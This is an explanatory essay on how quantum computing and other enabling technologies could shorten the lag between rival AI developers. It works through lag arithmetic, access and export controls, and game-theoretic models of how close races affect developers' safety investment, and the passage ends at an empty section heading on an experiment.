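# Quantum Computing and Other Enabling Technologies as Accelerators of the AI Race

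## What are an enabling technology and a technology race?

An enabling technology is valuable mainly for the other work it speeds up or makes possible. Quantum computing is the example people name most often in the competition over artificial intelligence (AI). A quantum computer uses the physics of very small systems to do certain calculations that an ordinary computer could not finish in any useful time. This has led to the claim that a breakthrough in one supporting technology could shorten the time between the achievements of rival AI developers or rival states, and that the rivals would start to race once they saw how close they were.

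The claim is partly about technology and partly about behaviour, and either part could be true without the other. A better computer might help every developer equally without making any of them hurry. News of a breakthrough might also make developers rush years before the machine was useful to anyone. Telling such cases apart requires a few defined terms, a basic idea of what a quantum computer is, and a way to decide whether one side's success changed what the other side did.

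### Enabling technologies

Economists started with the concept of a general-purpose technology. The National Science Board, in *General Purpose Technologies* (2018), lists steam engines, electricity, semiconductors and the Internet as examples. David Teece, in *Profiting from innovation in the digital economy* (2018), gives the usual three criteria: many industries use the technology, it keeps improving, and it makes inventing easier in the industries that use it. He calls enabling technologies "junior" general-purpose technologies. They also improve and help others invent, but they need not have a measurable effect on a whole economy. He thinks there are hundreds of them, if not thousands.

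The boundary between the two terms is loose. Two years earlier, Teece had treated them as synonyms in *Enabling Technologies*, an entry in The Palgrave Encyclopedia of Strategic Management. One of his own examples from 2018, container shipping, hardly fits his definition. The definition calls for continued improvement, and containers have changed little over the years. Yet an econometric study he cites found that containers raised the value of trade by 1,240% for 22 countries that adopted them between 1967 and 1982. A claim about races depends on whether a technology speeds up other work, and it matters little whether the technology itself keeps improving.

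Teece also describes a delay between a technology's invention and its use. The first laser, built around 1960, had no obvious application. AI gained currency in the 1950s but became commercially interesting only once processors and memory were cheaper and faster, which makes those components enabling technologies for AI. News of a breakthrough, however, spreads within a day. If a quantum breakthrough changes what AI developers do within weeks, they can only be reacting to the news, because the machine will not yet have contributed anything.

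Teece adds that the pioneers of an enabling technology typically keep only a tiny fraction of the value it creates. The rest goes to others, so he concludes that private firms will invest too little in such technologies without government support. Those others can include rivals, so a supporting technology that anyone can buy or copy may help a follower at least as much as it helps the firm that invented it.

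### Qubits and error correction

An ordinary computer works on bits, each of which is either 0 or 1. A *qubit* can be in a weighted combination of the two, and measuring it yields 0 or 1 with probabilities that depend on the weights. Describing *n* qubits together takes 2ⁿ weights, or about a quadrillion for fifty qubits. Measuring those fifty qubits yields only fifty ordinary bits, so a quantum computer cannot simply try every possibility at once and read off the best. But the weights can be negative as well as positive, so they can cancel, and a quantum algorithm is a sequence of steps that makes the weights of wrong answers cancel and those of right answers add up. Researchers know how to do this for only some problems. *White House Releases Executive Orders on Quantum Computing* (Willrich, 2026) describes quantum computers as "far faster than standard computers", which is true only for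 particular calculations.

Errors are the practical obstacle to quantum computing. A *physical qubit* is one hardware element, such as a single trapped ion or a superconducting circuit, and heat or stray fields easily disturb it. If one operation in a thousand goes wrong, a calculation of a thousand operations finishes without an error about 37% of the time, and one of a million operations practically never does. Many of the most valuable quantum algorithms need far more than a million operations.

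The remedy resembles an old method from ordinary computing, in which a bit is stored three times and read by majority vote. If each copy flips with probability *p*, the vote fails when two or three copies flip, which has probability 3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³. When *p* is 1%, that is about 0.03%, and using five copies lowers it to about 0.001%. If each copy flipped more than half the time, however, adding copies would make the vote fail more often.

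Quantum error correction uses the same logic but is harder, because nobody can copy an unknown quantum state and measuring a qubit destroys the combination it was in. Engineers therefore spread the state of one qubit over many and measure only whether groups of them still agree, which reveals errors without revealing the state. The checks are also prone to error, so the hardware has to be much better than in the voting example. In the most studied scheme, adding hardware helps only if operations fail less than about once in a hundred times; above that rate, it just adds more errors.

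A *logical qubit* is one reliable qubit built this way from many physical ones. A *fault-tolerant quantum computer* corrects its own errors well enough to run long calculations. According to Quantum.world's *The Daily · Saturday 21 November 2026* (2026), the hardware maker Quantinuum and the bank JPMorganChase ran two known quantum algorithms on error-corrected qubits. The largest trial of one of them used 12 logical qubits, 97 physical qubits (about eight for each logical one) and 2,132 operations on pairs of physical qubits. At one error per thousand operations, an uncorrected run of that length would finish without an error about one time in eight. The researchers said that they had used fault-tolerant components but had not established fault tolerance for the computation as a whole. Plans for large machines usually assume many more physical qubits per logical one, because longer calculations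 need lower error rates.

People also disagree about what counts as a logical qubit. Microsoft and the start-up Qolab have proposed four conditions that a logical qubit must meet to count as scalable, and *Scalable Logical Qubits*, by the consultant Marin Ivezic (2026), checks ten published studies against them. A company can announce a logical qubit that meets one standard but not another, so a count of logical qubits means little unless one knows which standard the company used.

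### Who is competing at the end of 2026

The leading AI developers are American companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Their main challengers are Chinese companies, and both governments treat AI as a matter of national power. Google also competes in quantum computing, as do IBM, Microsoft, Quantinuum and many smaller firms. China's quantum computing effort relies more on state-funded universities and laboratories.

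On 22 June 2026, President Trump signed two orders on quantum technology, with the president of Google and the chief executive of IBM beside him (Good Morning America, 2026). One launches a national effort to build a quantum computer powerful enough for scientific research, and the other tells federal agencies to prepare their encryption for such computers. According to *Trump signs orders calling for a powerful quantum computer by 2028* (Stanciuc, 2026), the government aims to build the research computer by 2028 and is investing $2 billion in nine firms in return for equity. On 25 November, the European Commission proposed a Quantum Act to turn European research into products and secure the supply of parts. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said that "Europe needs to accelerate now" (European Commission, *Commission proposes Quantum Act and new Sovereign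 Tech Equity Fund*).

### Milestones, lags and races

A *milestone* is a dated, recognisable achievement, such as a first test, a first working machine or a first model of a given ability. To be useful, it needs a threshold that an outsider could check. One example is Atom Computing's array of 1,180 physical qubits, which the company announced on 24 October 2023. Quantum Brief's *Quantum roadmap tracker* includes it in a list of fifty milestones from 21 companies, which have delivered 27, let two slip and so far only announced the other 21. The list uses the term loosely, since it also includes Atom Computing's advance to a later stage of a US defence research programme, which is a judgement about the company rather than something its machine did.

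The *lag* is the calendar time between the leader reaching a milestone and a follower reaching it. The United States tested its first atomic bomb in July 1945 and the Soviet Union in August 1949, a lag of just over four years. The lag alone does not indicate what either side knew about the other.

The EA Forum's *Technology race* entry defines a technology race as a competitive dynamic between rival teams to be the first to develop a powerful technology. This would include two teams that both want to be first but work exactly as they would alone. A claim about what a race causes needs a narrower definition: a competition in which each side goes faster, or takes more risk, because of what it believes about a rival's progress. Britain and Germany were racing in this sense before the First World War, when alarm at German shipbuilding led Britain to order more battleships. The belief need not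 be true, and the side in front can race too. In the White House's *Ushering in the Next Frontier of Quantum Innovation* (2026), the text of the first June order, the president justifies a larger effort by saying that "other nations move quickly to challenge American leadership". At the signing he said "We're already the leader by a lot" (The Free Press Journal, *US President Donald Trump signs quantum tech executive orders*).

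The *announcement effect* is the change in a rival's effort or schedule caused by learning of a breakthrough, excluding progress the rival would have made anyway. For example, if a laboratory plans to finish a machine in 2032 but finishes in 2031 because it heard in 2029 that a competitor had one, the effect is a one-year speedup.

### Three meanings of "speeding up"

People who say that a rival "sped up" may mean that it spent more money, reached a milestone earlier, or put less into safety. These often happen together, but they need not. Suppose an AI developer has 80 engineers building a system and 20 testing whether it is safe, and the remaining 480 engineer-months of building work will take six months. If the developer moves ten engineers from testing to building, and the work divides evenly, it finishes in five and a third months. That is about three weeks sooner with no extra spending,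 but with half the safety effort. Hiring ten new engineers to build instead would achieve the same date at a higher cost and leave the testing unchanged. If the project is waiting for a delivery of chips, neither change would make it finish sooner.

Money is the easiest of the three to observe and probably the weakest evidence. Governments announce sums long before anyone spends them. Euronews' *EU unveils €50 billion quantum industry investment plans* (2026) describes the European plan of November 2026 as a quantum programme, while CNA's *EU plans 50 billion euro investment in AI, quantum computing* (2026) says the same sum also covers AI. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Quantum Leap* (2026) gives the figure as "up to" €50 billion. According to Xinhua's *EU proposes Quantum Act to boost quantum technology industry* (2026), the proposed law allocates no fixed budget and still needs approval from the European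 Parliament and the Council of the EU.

A follower can also reach a milestone earlier without adding staff, because knowing that one approach works lets it move people there from approaches that now look unpromising. Safety effort is the hardest to see from outside, since developers seldom publish how many people do the testing or how long they had for it. The fear that developers will cut corners on safety is mainly about AI and weapons. The builders of a quantum computer have few precautions to skip, since most of the protective work is the move to *post-quantum cryptography*, encryption designed to withstand such machines, and that is a job for everyone who uses encryption.

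### Testing for an announcement effect

Three questions can be put to any historical case in which one side's breakthrough supposedly spurred on another:

1. Did the rival already have a programme?
2. Did a dated decision follow the news, and did the people who took it cite the news?
3. Did a milestone move against an earlier schedule?

If a rival with no programme starts one a month after the news, that is a clear sign that the news affected its effort. But it had no earlier schedule, so nobody can measure how far its milestones moved. A rival with an existing programme may have left a schedule to compare with, but it is harder to show that the news caused any change, since the programme might have made the same progress anyway. The decision must cite the news because budgets rise for many reasons. Even a citation is limited evidence, since officials who already wanted the money have good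 reason to point to a foreign success. Secret programmes present the opposite problem because they can respond to news without leaving a public decision to find.

The size of an announcement effect is the date on which the follower would have reached the goal without the news, minus the date on which it did, but the first date is a counterfactual that can't be observed. Rivals often draw on the same published science and components, so they may reach the goal close together without either having reacted to the other. The follower's schedule from before the news is the best available estimate of the missing date, but a poor one, because large projects usually run late. A follower that keeps to its schedule after hearing of a rival's success may therefore have sped up. The cases that come to mind are also a biased sample, because historians write far more about breakthroughs that rivals responded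 to than about those they ignored.

The European Commission announced its Quantum Act in a strategy it adopted in July 2025, eleven months before Trump signed the American orders. The EU and its member states had already invested more than €11 billion in quantum technologies in the previous five years. The orders may have affected the Act's contents or urgency, but they cannot be the reason the Commission proposed it. The Act can look like a response because it came five months after the orders, the Commission spoke of accelerating, and CNA described the aim as not losing further ground to the United States and China. As a milestone, the Act's aim of helping to make Europe "a global leader in quantum technologies by 2030" has a date but no threshold that an outsider could check.

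## How can one technology shorten the gap between rivals?

A supporting technology can change the gap between two rivals even if neither reacts to the other. If both keep the same staff and plans, the change depends on how much the technology speeds up their work and how soon each gets it. A small calculation with invented numbers shows how.

### Calculating the lag

Two developers work towards the same milestone at the same pace. The leader has *W* months of work left and the follower has *W* + *g*, so without new technology the follower would reach the milestone *g* months after the leader. In month 0 the leader gets a technology that makes research *k* times faster. The follower gets it *d* months later.

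The leader now finishes in month *W*/*k*. The follower works for *d* months at the old pace, which leaves *W* + *g* − *d* months of work, and does the rest *k* times faster. It finishes in month *d* + (*W* + *g* − *d*)/*k*. When one date is subtracted from the other, *W* cancels, and the new lag is

(*g* + (*k* − 1)*d*) / *k*

provided the follower gets the technology before it finishes. Suppose the follower starts 12 months behind, research becomes four times faster, and the leader has 24 months of work left. The leader then finishes in month 6, and the follower's date depends on when it gets access:

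| Follower gets the technology | Follower finishes | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Month 0 | Month 9 | 3 months |
| Month 6 | Month 13.5 | 7.5 months |
| Month 12 | Month 18 | 12 months |
| Month 18 | Month 22.5 | 16.5 months |
| Never | Month 36 | 30 months |

The lag shrinks only if the follower's delay in getting the technology, *d*, is shorter than its existing lag, *g*. A follower that gets it after exactly 12 months has 24 months of work left, just as the leader had when it got the technology, so it repeats the leader's progress a year late. A larger *k* affects how much the lag changes, but not whether it shrinks or grows. For a very powerful technology, the lag comes close to *d*, and the old lead hardly matters.

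The lag between rivals can shrink even as the gap in their abilities grows. In the six-month case, the leader does 24 months' worth of work before the follower gets the technology, while the follower does six. The gap in work therefore grows from 12 months to 30, measured at the old pace, but the follower can cover it in 7.5 months once it has the technology. The gap in work matters more to a state worried about what a rival could do to it tomorrow, while the lag better measures how long the leader will have a capability to itself.

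### When only part of the work speeds up

The calculation assumes that the technology speeds up the whole project. AI research includes collecting data, writing code, running experiments and working out what the results mean, and a new kind of computer would speed up only some of this work. Amdahl's law, which computer designers use to estimate the benefit of speeding up one part of a calculation, applies here. If a share *p* of the work becomes *s* times as fast, the whole project runs 1/(1 − *p* + *p*/*s*) times as fast. If a tenth of the work becomes instant, the other nine tenths still take as long as before, so the project runs only 1/0.9, or about 1.11, times as fast. To make it run four times as fast, three quarters of the work would have to become instant.

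With a speedup of 1.11, the 12-month lag falls to 10.8 months if both sides get access immediately. If only the leader gets access, the lag grows to 14.4 months, compared with 30 months in the earlier case. An ordinary delay in a large project could hide either change.

The effect on the lag also depends on which part of the work the technology speeds up. If the technology makes a four-month stage instant after the leader has completed it, only the follower saves time, and the lag falls from 12 months to eight. This is an exception to the rule about *d* and *g*, because the follower saves the four months as long as it has the technology before it reaches that stage, however long the leader has had it.

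### Cheaper entry and other routes

A technology can also make a field cheap enough for newcomers to enter. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) models how this happens in AI. Training an AI model, the stage in which it learns from data, takes a lot of computing power. Better chips provide more calculations per dollar, and better algorithms need fewer calculations to reach the same result. Training a program to classify a standard set of pictures with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

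Pilz and colleagues separate two effects of falling costs. *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (Tucker et al., 2020) had earlier described the same effects for savings in training data. Through the *access effect*, more developers can afford a given level of performance. Through the *performance effect*, the same budget buys better performance. Because the leader benefits from the second effect, it has moved ahead by the time newcomers reach its old level. When a new ability first becomes affordable, the biggest spenders may have it to themselves until costs fall further.

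Suppose the cost of any given ability halves every year and the follower has a quarter of the leader's budget. The follower must wait for two halvings, so it is 24 months behind. If costs start to halve every six months, the lag drops to 12 months. A single fourfold drop in cost would let the follower immediately afford everything the leader could afford the day before, but the follower would still reach the leader's later milestones 24 months after the leader does. Only a lasting increase in the rate at which costs fall would shorten that lag.

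Leaders can also spend more. Pilz and colleagues put the cost of training OpenAI's GPT-3 at about $4.6 million in 2020, and cite a reported cost of up to $100 million for GPT-4 in 2023. In the example, the lag grows by a year each time the leader doubles its budget relative to the follower's. Falling costs can thus bring in many new developers while the gap between them and the leader widens.

A shared bottleneck, such as a material that nobody can yet make, holds up everyone, so the follower catches up while the leader waits. If the leader reaches the bottleneck nine months before somebody removes it, a follower that was 12 months behind arrives three months after the removal, so the lag has fallen to three months. Removing the bottleneck for everyone stops the gap from narrowing further. If only the leader can get past it, the gap widens for as long as the follower is stuck.

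A limit on useful performance also shortens the gap between rivals. Programs have recognised handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so the leaders in that task have little left to gain from better computers, and others can catch up. Pilz and colleagues point out that a leader can still keep its position if its customers find it costly to switch. A technology that raised such a limit would give the biggest spenders room to pull ahead again.

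Some breakthroughs reduce the value of what the leader has already built. The British battleship HMS Dreadnought, launched in 1906, made older battleships look outdated, and Britain had more of those than any other country. Such a breakthrough narrows the gap because rivals start again from nearly the same point, though whoever introduces the new technology starts a little ahead. If nine months of a 12-month lead consist of work that nobody needs any more, three months remain, plus any head start on the new method. An AI developer's chips could lose their value this way if a different kind of computer replaced them, but its staff and data would probably keep theirs.

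Finally, a supplier can sell the same tool to all sides, as happened when rival human genome projects bought the same gene-sequencing machines. The delay *d* is then close to zero, so the lag shrinks to *g*/*k*, or three months in the first example. But the gap in work stays at 12 months, and a richer buyer can buy more machines. Even a small lead can be worth a lot in fields such as automated trading, where a slightly faster firm may take most of the profit.

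### Who would have access to quantum computers

Few organisations could build a large quantum computer, so *d* would depend heavily on what the builders and their governments allowed. In *Implications of Quantum Computing for Artificial Intelligence Alignment Research*, Sevilla and Moreno (2019) asked whether this concentration could affect the development of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most kinds of intellectual work at least as well as people. They left the question open, and it arises only if quantum computers speed up AI, which is uncertain. They expected quantum computing to lead to a *compute overhang* rather than new insights into AI. A compute overhang is a sudden surplus of computing power that makes known methods practical all at once. If they are right, rivals who know the same methods will differ mainly in their access to the machines.

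According to Manufacturing Dive, the American government plans to give $2 billion to nine firms working on quantum computing. IBM would get half, for a subsidiary that makes superconducting wafers, the discs that manufacturers cut into chips. GlobalFoundries, a chip manufacturer, would get $375 million for a factory that can work with several types of quantum computer. If that factory served many American builders, their shared access to it would narrow the gaps among them, but it wouldn't necessarily help a foreign competitor.

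Most AI developers would probably rent a quantum computer over the internet. Krause (2024), in *The Quantum Race*, reported that Alphabet, Amazon, IBM and Microsoft hoped to sell such access, and warned that this could deepen dependence on a few cloud companies. Renting can reduce *d* to almost nothing, since the customer does not have to build or install anything. But the owner can use the machine before anyone else and reserve most of its computing time. Pilz and colleagues describe this advantage for the AI chips developed by Google, Meta and Amazon, whose internal teams probably pay less for the chips and get them earlier.

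Getting access to a technology at the same time does not guarantee that the lag between rivals will shrink. Suppose one company owns a quantum computer and a rival rents time on it. Both start using it on the same day, but the owner's research becomes four times faster and the renter's only twice as fast. If the owner had 24 months of work left at its old pace and the renter had 36, they would finish in 6 and 18 months, and the lag would still be 12 months. Google, which competes in both quantum computing and AI, could be the owner, while its AI competitors rent.

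Governments can make *d* longer with export controls. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Control List Additions and Revisions* (2024), American exporters need a licence to send a quantum computer to any country if it has at least 34 working, connected physical qubits with low enough error rates. Exports to countries with equivalent controls can qualify for an exception. When reviewing licence applications, officials presume approval for close partners and denial for a group of countries that includes China. The rule considers both the number of qubits and their error rate because a small machine with very good qubits may be easier to enlarge than a bigger one with poor qubits.

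The threshold is low compared with what a useful machine would need. Describing 34 qubits takes about 17 billion weights, which fit in a large server's memory, so an ordinary computer can simulate such a machine. The restriction makes more sense as a way to slow the construction of later, larger machines. It also covers some of the equipment for developing them, such as the cryogenic wafer prober, which tests quantum chips at very low temperatures. The Bureau of Industry and Security justified including the prober partly because it saves testing time, which makes the prober an enabling technology for quantum computing itself.

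The 2024 rule left open a large channel for transferring the technology, because it let organisations share quantum technology and software with citizens of the restricted countries, such as foreign staff in American laboratories, subject to annual reports. The order that President Trump signed in June 2026 aims to make controls more uniform across countries. According to PostQuantum, a consultant's website, the order also aims to keep critical quantum components and equipment from countries of concern.

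Export controls are less effective if a foreign company can rent the hardware. The US government has addressed this problem for AI chips with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which requires a licence to export advanced chips to overseas data centres that provide significant computing power to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or other restricted countries. The rule took effect on 19 November, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A government could restrict the rental of quantum computers similarly. Such a rule would probably be easier to enforce while there are only a few large machines to watch.

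The Belfer Center's *Another Technology Race*, which draws on interviews with more than ten quantum specialists in China, offers some evidence of how such restrictions work in practice. IBM's quantum programming software, Qiskit, was no longer available to users there, but academics at Peking University got around the restriction with virtual private networks, which hide a user's location. That works for software, though a company renting out scarce machine time could check its customers more closely. Officials at China's science ministry said that export controls had a small effect on development schedules and were pushing the country to depend less on foreign suppliers. But they had an obvious reason to play down the damage, and the interviews took place too soon after the 2024 rule to establish its effect.

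Everyone the researcher interviewed thought the United States was ahead in quantum computing, by an estimated three to five years at least. This is a rough estimate from a small group. If that estimate is right and Chinese AI developers could neither buy nor rent an American machine, *d* would be at least 36 months, and any lag in AI shorter than that would grow. In the example with a 12-month lag and a fourfold speedup, the follower would get the technology in month 36, when it would have finished the work anyway. The lag would be 30 months, the same as if the follower had never had access. If the machine instead made only a tenth of the work instant, the lag would be 14.4 months.

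Concentrated access to quantum computers would matter less if the machines helped AI indirectly. Sevilla and Moreno also asked whether quantum computers might lead to better ordinary computers, since one of their most promising uses is in materials science. A developer could then benefit by buying improved chips, without using a quantum computer. How long it waited would depend on who was allowed to buy the chips.

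## Does a smaller gap make rivals take more risks?

A leader that is a year ahead can spend part of that year on testing. If a new technology cuts the lead to three months, the leader may choose to test less. Economists and political scientists have built mathematical models of this choice. In several models, a close race is the most dangerous. In others, the follower is most reckless when it is somewhat behind, or the size of the gap matters less than what each side expects the other to do.

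### A lead as a budget for safety

Much of the later work builds on a model that Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman proposed in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013) and published in a journal in 2016. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a *capability* *c*, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a *safety level* *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works as intended with probability equal to the winning team's *s*, and otherwise causes a disaster.

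A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the *enmity* between the teams. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) gives the example of an enmity of 0.4, which means that a firm considers a rival's victory 40% as bad as a disaster. At an enmity of 1, the two are equally bad to the firm.

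Suppose that all the teams know each other's capabilities, and that the best team leads the second by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the second team can overtake it only by cutting its own safety below *s* − Δ. Winning that way is worth slightly less than *s* − Δ to the second team, because that is its chance of avoiding a disaster. Letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). Overtaking therefore doesn't pay as long as *s* − Δ is no more than *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*. The leader wants as much safety as it can afford without losing first place, so it chooses

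*s* = Δ/*e*, or 1 if Δ is at least *e*.

This matches Armstrong and colleagues' formula. With an enmity of 0.5, a leader that is 0.4 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.8, and the chance of disaster is 20%. A leader that is only 0.1 ahead chooses 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%. If that leader chose 0.3 instead, the second team could win with a safety level just under 0.2. The second team would do this because winning would be worth more to it than the 0.15 it would get by letting the leader win. The second team never wins in this model, but the leader cuts its precautions because the second team would otherwise overtake it.

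The model measures the lead, Δ, as the leader's head start divided by the time that full precautions would take. If full precautions take 24 months and the leader is 12 months ahead, Δ is 0.5, and at an enmity of 0.5 the leader is fully safe. If a new technology then lets both sides build four times faster, the lead shrinks to three months. If safety work also becomes four times faster, full precautions take six months, Δ is still 0.5, and the leader stays fully safe. If safety work still takes 24 months, Δ falls to 0.125 and the leader's safety falls to 0.25. In this model, a shorter lead is dangerous only when building speeds up more than safety work does.

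### What rivals know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know less. If no team knows any capability, even its own, all *n* teams choose a safety level of μ/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1. If each team knows only its own capability *x*, it chooses *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), again up to 1. Their formulas give the following average chances of disaster for two teams:

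| Range of capability (μ) | Enmity (*e*) | No information | Own capability only | Everyone's capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 4 | 1 | 0% | 8% | 23% |

A team that knows nothing about its own position is cautious, because cutting safety brings a definite risk and only a small improvement in its chance of winning. When teams know only their own capability, the weak ones cut safety, but a weak team wins only if all the others are weak too. When capabilities are public, two strong teams can both cut safety if they are close, because each fears losing to the other. Adding teams usually increases the danger. With μ and *e* both at 1 and capabilities public, going from two teams to five raises the chance of disaster from 67% to 83%.

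These results depend on the assumption that the highest score always wins, however small the margin. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to a race between two states. In its model, a state whose score is *k* higher than its rival's wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−*mk*)), where *m* is the *decisiveness* of the race. A lead of 0.2 gives a 55% chance of winning when *m* is 1, 77% when it is 6, and 98% when it is 20. As *m* grows without limit, the formula Δ/*e* reappears.

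Emery-Xu and colleagues found that when rivals' capabilities are revealed, states that learn they are far apart compete less, while states that learn they are close cut safety drastically. The second effect is large enough to make public information more dangerous than private information only in highly decisive races. In the case they plot, the switch comes when *m* is about 6. An announced breakthrough could therefore make a race safer or more dangerous, depending on the gap it reveals and on how much a small lead is worth.

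Decisiveness is hard to measure, but Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that it rises as researchers become surer of what the work requires. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, so nobody could say how much a given effort would improve a country's chances. Emery-Xu and colleagues also considered races in which the loser's tests can cause a disaster too. Each state then benefits less from its own precautions, so both take fewer.

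### Followers that give up

In economists' models of patent races, firms choose how much effort to make, and safety is not a factor. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert, Stiglitz and Tirole, 1983) showed that even a tiny lead can end such a race. If the leader can see what the follower is doing and can match any burst of effort, the follower would spend money and still lose, so it drops out at once and the leader can proceed at a leisurely pace. The follower stays in if it can get ahead before the leader notices, or if a single discovery could put it ahead.

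*Racing with Uncertainty* (Harris and Vickers, 1987) models a race in which progress depends partly on luck, so a small lead does not settle the outcome. In the model, the leader works harder than the follower, and both work harder as the gap narrows.

Suppose a patent is worth $100 million and a follower would have to spend another $20 million to stay in the race. With a 10% chance of winning, the follower expects to lose $10 million, so it quits. If a new research tool raises its chance to 40%, it expects to gain $20 million and carries on. A tool that only the leader has could instead lower the follower's chance enough to make it quit, ending the race. This might make AI development safer, since a leader without a serious challenger has less reason to hurry. But patent-race theory doesn't imply that the leader would spend the extra time on precautions.

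### Followers that gamble

A follower may have a third option, using a technology before understanding it. The working paper *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that gain knowledge at random times. In each period a state can wait or deploy any version of the technology that it knows how to build. More capable versions are more likely to win the competition but also more likely to cause a disaster for both sides.

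Whether a close race is safer depends on the enmity between the rivals and on how capable the follower is. The follower waits if enmity is moderate or it has little chance of winning, and the danger rises if it later catches up. If enmity is high and the follower is fairly capable, it gambles on a technology it does not yet understand. Stafford and colleagues compare a follower in this position to a runner who is close enough to win, but only by cutting a corner. If the follower catches up, the danger falls because it no longer needs to gamble.

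This is the opposite of the result in *Racing to the Precipice*, where a larger lead is always at least as safe as a smaller one. In that model, the leader can lower its own safety just enough that the follower never gambles. In the later model, the leader may prefer to wait for more knowledge while the follower acts.

Making the technology safer does not always help either. Stafford and colleagues give an example with an enmity of 0.3, assuming the race goes in the safest way it could. If the most capable version carries less than about a 17% risk of disaster each time a state deploys it, both states deploy it at every stage. Between about 17% and 20%, they deploy it only when they are level. Above 20%, they never deploy it. Cutting the risk from 21% to 16% could therefore make an eventual disaster more likely, because states would start deploying a version they had previously left alone.

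The size of the gap also affects whether rivals can make a deal. In another working paper, *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) examined agreements in which the leader shares some of its discoveries and the follower stops pursuing the most dangerous technology. Their precedent is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries without nuclear weapons agree not to build them and receive help with civilian nuclear energy.

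Paying the follower to stop works less well than sharing knowledge with it. If the leader pays in instalments, it has no reason to continue once it is too far ahead for the follower to catch up. If it pays everything at once, the follower can take the money and resume the race. Shared knowledge keeps the follower strong enough to re-enter if the leader breaks the agreement. Stafford and Trager found that when the rewards for winning are high, such deals work only if the gap is neither too large nor too small. A leader that is far enough ahead doesn't need a deal, so a technology that suddenly widened the gap could end an agreement that had kept both sides from racing.

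### AI companies that watch each other

Companies can also change speed from month to month and respond to what a rival does. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two AI firms that each choose a speed between 0 and 1. Safety research advances at a fixed speed *g*, below 1. Once the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, it risks a disaster that would end both firms' profits. A firm's own progress raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at rate β.

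The outcome depends on how dangerous racing is, summarised as a single hazard rate. If the rate is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), the firms race. If it is above (1 − *g*)α, both firms racing all the time isn't stable, and they can instead keep pace with safety research. Between those values, either pattern can be stable. For example, with α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = 0.5, the two cutoffs are 0.5 and 1.

Fudenberg and Koh work through a case with a hazard rate of 0.9, in which one firm is slightly ahead of its rival and level with safety research. If the leader expects its rival to slow down after catching up, it waits. If it expects the rival to keep racing, it races immediately, because racing earns it 0.3448 per unit of its current profit and waiting earns it 0.3396. The gap is the same in both cases, and only the leader's expectation differs. The follower races to catch up either way, partly because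 falling further behind would make the leader less willing to wait. A smaller gap can therefore help bring about restraint, which does not happen in Armstrong and colleagues' model.

Secrecy makes restraint harder. If a firm can hide its internal progress for *L* months, it can race undetected and build up a lead of *L*(1 − *g*). With *g* at 0.5 and a six-month delay, the lead is three months of full-speed work. In the middle range of danger, mutual restraint can survive only if the delay is short enough, unless the hazard is severe. A technology that doubled the firms' top speed but left safety research as slow as before would increase the hidden lead from three to nine months of work at the old full speed. In the one-off race of Armstrong and colleagues, transparency often increases risk. Here it reduces risk because the firms can respond to a rival's acceleration, so each has less to gain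 by accelerating.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, by the economist Li Gan (2026), estimates how much competition speeds up AI companies. In the main scenario, three companies take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If all three had to follow the same level of research effort, set to maximise their joint payoff, they would take 69 months and the chance would be 6%. The 18 months and the 75% are assumptions from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan chose the strength of competition to fit them. Only the 69 months and the 6% are results, and they depend heavily on how much each extra month of safety research is assumed to help.

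The companies hurry because each wants to win a commercial prize and counts only its own share of the danger it creates. Gan attributes 65% of the difference in catastrophe risk to the contest for the prize, but only 44% if the scenario's 75% risk is replaced by 25%. The race is also faster with more companies, with the transition taking about 28 months with two and under 15 with four. A technology that makes AI development cheap enough for newcomers could therefore increase the danger even if the gap between the existing leaders stays the same.

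The prize formula also gives a rough estimate of how much the gap matters. Gan assumes that a one-year head start multiplies a company's odds against a rival by about 2.5. Finishing a month sooner then raises either company's chance of winning by about 1.5 percentage points if the two are 12 months apart, and by about 1.9 points if they are three months apart. Cutting the lag from a year to three months therefore increases the reward for speed by about a fifth. In the example based on Armstrong and colleagues' formula, the same cut removed three quarters of the leader's safety if safety work did not speed up. The two models measure different things, but the contrast is a reason not to rely on either for the size of the effect.

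Gan also considers companies that publish every finding immediately. These companies are always level, but they slow to the pace of the common rule because none can get ahead and each bears all the danger that its research adds. In the other models, closeness is dangerous because a little more speed can change who wins. A technology that brought rivals level would keep this incentive to speed up if each could still pull ahead, but would remove it if they could only advance together. Real companies, however, publish late and keep some work private.

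### An experiment on falling behind

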